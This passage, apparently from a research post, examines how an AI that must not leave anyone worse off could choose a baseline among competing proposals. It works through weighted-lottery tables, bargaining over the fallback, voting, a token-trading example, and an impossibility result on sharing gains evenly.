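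Large enough gains would solve the problem. An option that gave the three people 14, 12 and 10 would pass every baseline in the example, and Drexler's thousandfold expansion might produce many such options. So the test is worth trying first, and the case that an action harms nobody is much stronger if it passes every baseline than if it passes only one. The test still needs a second rule for cases where no option passes.

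A softer version would require an action to pass only most of the baselines. W, X and doing nothing each pass two of the three, and only Y fails. But every option passes the threat point, so that baseline doesn't help distinguish between them. A designer could permit more actions by adding more baselines as low as that one.

Another approach is to use a lottery over the baselines. If the no-AI path has probability $w$ and the status quo has probability $1 - w$, each person's baseline is the weighted average of the values they assign to the two, on their own scale.

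| Weight on the no-AI path | Baselines for A, B and C | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 6, 4 | W |
| 50% | 11, 4.5, 4.5 | W |
| 60% | 11.2, 4.2, 4.6 | nothing |
| 67% (two-thirds) | 11.3, 4, 4.7 | X |
| 100% | 12, 3, 5 | X and doing nothing |

A compromise can therefore be worse than either side's proposal. At 60%, W is ruled out because it gives A 11, which is below A's baseline, and X is ruled out because it gives B 4, which is below B's baseline.

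### Bargaining over the baseline

The three could negotiate the weight. A wants at least two-thirds on the no-AI path, because A then gets 13 from X instead of 11. B wants 50% or less, because B then gets 9 from W instead of 4. But we can't say which result would be fair, or even which results everybody would accept, without knowing what happens if the talks fail.

If failure of the talks about the baseline means that nobody uses the AI, the three end up at (12, 3, 5). A will then reject W, and X is the only option that all three prefer to failure. If failure means keeping what they have today, only W is acceptable to all of them. If it means a fight, the Nash formula selects W, as it did before. The fallback for these talks has the same effect as the baseline itself, and negotiating that fallback requires another one.

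*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* encounters this problem while discussing Critch's theorem. It interprets his shifting weights as a kind of money that the owners bet with. It then suggests letting the owners bargain over what the machine does, which would require defining each owner's baseline if no trade takes place.

The regress stops in practice, because real talks that fail have a real result. But that result isn't neutral between A and B. In the example, nobody can fall back on today's positions, since B's trade declines if the AI does nothing. The only possible fallbacks are the no-AI path, which A prefers as a baseline, and a fight, in which A is the strongest. Leaving the question to actual negotiation therefore means accepting the advantages people bring to it.

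Voting would give a different answer. C gets 7 from W and 6 from X, so B and C would outvote A and choose the status quo as the baseline. A would then get 11, but expected 12 without the AI. By A's estimate, the majority would have imposed a loss, which a Pareto constraint was supposed to prevent.

Agreeing on the fallback might not end the argument either. In the example from *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob have to divide 100 tokens and get nothing if they disagree. Alice can exchange a token for one cent, and Bob can exchange one for $10 million. The post recommends that Bob take all the tokens and give Alice half of the resulting $1 billion. One commenter thought that a purely rational Alice couldn't expect more than $1, the most she could earn from the tokens herself. Another thought an equal split ignored Bob's better exchange rate. The author replied that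 Bob's rate was just luck, but that if he had paid heavily for it, he should get his costs back first. That would make his past spending part of the baseline.

### An impossibility result about sharing gains evenly

When people disagree about the baseline, a consistent decision maker can't always choose a result that is fair by every proposed baseline, for example one that shares the gains as evenly as possible whatever the starting point. Morton and Østerdal (2026) prove this in *Balance and Baselines*, a working paper from Copenhagen Business School.

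The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the decision maker cares only about outcomes, so the ranking of two final results doesn't depend on where people started. The second is that, whatever the baseline, the decision maker strictly prefers gains that are better balanced between people or between categories of spending. An invented example shows how the two assumptions conflict.

| Final result | Gains from (0, 0) | Gains from (4, 0) |
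|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 5 and 5 | 1 and 5 |
| (7, 3) | 7 and 3 | 3 and 3 |

Starting from (0, 0), the decision maker must prefer (5, 5) to (7, 3). Starting from (4, 0), they must prefer (7, 3) to (5, 5). A decision maker who cares only about final results must rank the two the same way both times, so the assumptions cannot all hold.

Morton and Østerdal also show that if the decision maker keeps the first assumption and weakens the second, the only consistent rule is a weighted sum. This result also relies on standard conditions, such as that more is better and that small changes don't cause jumps in the ranking. With equal weights, the rule ranks (5, 5), (7, 3) and (10, 0) equally.

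The theorem affects the choice among actions that pass the Pareto constraint, but not the constraint itself, which doesn't favor balanced gains. An AI that adds up gains needs a common unit for different people's welfare, and it may give everything above the floor to one person. I think it is more reasonable to give up the first assumption, as the Nash formula does. But an AI that uses the formula has to be told whether those two people started at (0, 0) or at (4, 0), and if they disagree about that, it can't satisfy both by splitting the gains evenly.
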